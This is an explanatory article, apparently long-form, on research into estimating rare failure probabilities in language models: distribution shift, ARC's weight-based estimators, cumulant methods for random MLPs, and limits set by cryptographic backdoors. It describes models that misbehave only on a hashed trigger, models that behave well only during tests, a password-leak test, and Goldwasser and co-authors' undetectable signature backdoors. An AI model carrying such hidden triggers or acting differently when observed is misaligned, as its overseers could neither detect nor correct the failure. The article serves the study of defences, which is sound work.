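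They then made P and Q differ. When the test prompts came only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the untrained model's squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training on the same split reduced the error by a factor of 58.7, compared with 60.6 when P and Q matched.

This is a good result for a shift that the developer already knows about. The training needed samples from the deployment distribution, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested only kinds of prompt that had been available in training. They also prove that the forecast can be badly wrong even when P and Q are very close by two standard measures, KL divergence and 1-Wasserstein distance. However small those differences are, the gap between the worst inputs of the two distributions can be arbitrarily large if the deployment is large enough. Suppose one input in a billion is of a new and dangerous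 kind. P and Q are then almost identical, but ten billion queries will contain about ten dangerous inputs.

On the toxic prompts, a gentler form of the training improved the forecasts in 33 of 40 cases and cut the total squared error by a factor of 3.2. The stronger form had ruined the models' ordinary replies in earlier runs on these prompts, and Schwarzer and Niekum link this to a penalty applied at the wrong token. Training could also lower the score without removing the behaviour. The password score covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later. In a check of 8,064 longer replies, the original model leaked it 388 times and the trained model never did.

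### A distribution wide enough for the unexpected

Wu and Hilton's wide reference distribution is meant for unforeseen shifts. If it is used as W, the ratio L turns a failure probability under W into a limit on the failure rate under Q.

The difficulty is how small the estimate has to be. Take a W that allows ten sensible tokens at each point of a text and treats them as equally likely. To guarantee a failure rate of at most one in a billion under Q, the failure probability under W must be at most 10^−9/L:

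| What changes in use | L | Failure probability needed under W |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 10^−9 |
| Any input may become 1,000 times as frequent | 10^3 | 10^−12 |
| Someone sends the same 25-token text every time | 10^25 | 10^−34 |
| Someone sends the same 100-token text every time | 10^100 | 10^−109 |

If a model always gives the same reply to the same input, a single 25-token text that causes a failure would add 10^−25 to the failure probability in the third case. A probability below 10^−25 therefore means that no such text causes a failure, and an analyst who establishes that bound has in effect proved a property for every input that W can produce.

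No existing experiment comes near these numbers. Wu and Hilton stopped at 10^−9 because they needed 4.3 billion runs to measure the true probabilities, and even then a token that rare appeared only about four times. Nobody could run a model enough times to check an estimate of 10^−34, so people would have to trust the reasoning behind the estimate for it to count as evidence.

An estimate of failure probability can be useful in training even if it is not accurate enough to support a guarantee. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that cause a failure and train the model to handle them. Wu and Hilton regard this as a special case of training a model to lower an estimate of its failure probability. Training against a better estimate could also reduce failures that the search has not found.

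### Triggers that no search can find

Some failures have causes that no search is likely to find. Wu and Hilton give an example with SHA-256, a standard hash function that turns any text into a random-looking string of 256 bits. There is no known practical way to find a text that produces a given string. A model could behave well unless the hash of its input equals one particular string. Whoever chose the string may have computed it from a text of their own, in which case they can trigger the failure whenever they like. Importance sampling would estimate the failure's probability as zero unless it found a text with that hash.

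Someone who understood the model's weights could do better, because they would see that the model computes a hash and compares it with a fixed string. If they treated the hash as random, they would estimate the probability of failure at 2^−256, or about 10^−77, without knowing any input that triggers it. This estimate is tiny but not zero, and a developer could train the model until the comparison disappears.

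The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, has concentrated on this approach since 2024. In an October 2025 talk, Hilton argued that examining a model's internals is more promising for rare events than only running the model. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three conditions at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, an analyst can estimate each probability separately and multiply them to get 10^−18. This takes about three million samples, while direct sampling would take about 10^18.

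ARC wants the independence to come from an analysis of the weights, since samples cannot confirm it at such low rates. Its researchers never assume that a network behaves on untested inputs as it did on tested ones. Suppose a network takes 100 bits as input and returns 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. An ordinary estimate of its average output would be 1. If a rough analysis of the weights suggested an average of 0, an estimator of the kind ARC wants would return 100/2^100, because the tests show the output for only 100 of the 2^100 inputs.

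That answer is badly wrong if the network always returns 1. ARC replies that a network with such a regular pattern must have a structure that explains it, and that the estimator should receive a description of this structure along with the weights. ARC conjectures that a short enough description always exists, and that estimators which use one can at least match random sampling. The rule is attractive if a model might behave well only during tests.

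### Calculating the probability from the weights

In the simplest case, the probability of a rare event can be calculated without sampling. If the inputs to a single unit are independent and follow the standard bell curve, their weighted sum *w*·*x* also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation ‖*w*‖. When ‖*w*‖ is 0.5, the sum exceeds 3 only if it is more than six standard deviations above its mean, and the formula for the bell curve gives this a probability of about 10^−9. Estimating that probability by sampling would take billions of random inputs.

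After a ReLU, the values no longer follow a bell curve, and the next layer mixes many of them together. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, therefore carry an approximate description of the distribution from layer to layer. It consists of cumulants, which are summary numbers such as means, variances and covariances. Higher cumulants describe how a distribution departs from the bell curve, and including more of them makes the description more accurate but slower to compute. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a fully connected network.)

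The test networks had four hidden layers of 256 units and random weights. To create a rare event, the last ReLU was replaced with a step that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The cumulant method used about as much arithmetic as running the network on 5,695 random inputs. Sampling that many inputs is worse than guessing zero once the probability of the event falls below one in 5,695. The cumulant method had a relative error of under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, around two in a million. It remained better than the alternatives until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower.

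So far, the method's advantage over sampling applies only to very simple networks. For ordinary averages, it was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling on networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient on networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling at this width. The comparison counts arithmetic operations, not running time, and Wu and colleagues report that operations making up a small part of the count take most of the running time.

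Trained networks are a much bigger obstacle. The method works because random weights make most higher cumulants small, but training can produce the coordinated patterns that the method leaves out. Wu and colleagues expect that an estimator for trained networks will need a record of how training changed the weights. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve the algorithms, but the contest also uses random networks.

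Another gap is that the experiments used independent values from a bell curve, while a chatbot's inputs are texts whose distribution nobody can write down. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes learning that distribution from samples and applying the strict rule only to the model. It argues that training may have selected the model's weights to look good to us, but nothing has selected the world's inputs for that purpose. This argument is less convincing when an attacker chooses the inputs.

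### Backdoors that the weights do not reveal

Reading the weights would expose the hash comparison, but someone could hide a trigger more carefully. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and co-authors showed how a contractor who trains a network for a client could plant an undetectable backdoor. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which anyone with the public key can check but only the holder of the private key can produce. The contractor builds the check into the network. If a slight change to an input encodes a valid signature, the network gives the answer the contractor wants. Otherwise, it behaves normally.

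The contractor can change the network's answer to practically any input, but a client who can only run the network has no practical way to find even one input on which it differs from an honestly trained one. Finding one would amount to forging a digital signature. Tests on clean inputs, searches and forecasts from near misses would therefore give the same results for both networks.

This version leaves the signature check in the weights, where an expert might recognise it. For some simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and co-authors also constructed backdoors that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, even a client with all the weights and the training data cannot detect in any feasible time. These backdoors were built deliberately and give no reason to think that ordinary training produces anything similar, but they do rule out a method that finds every rare failure in every finished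 network.

ARC's researcher accepts a related limit. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what the program does, and this would apply to neural networks too. The proposed answer is to monitor training from the start and record each structure as it forms, before anyone can disguise it. ARC doesn't yet know how to do this. The same researcher says the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning such structure into a better estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Even if ARC succeeds, a client who receives only the finished weights will have to trust the developer's record of the training.
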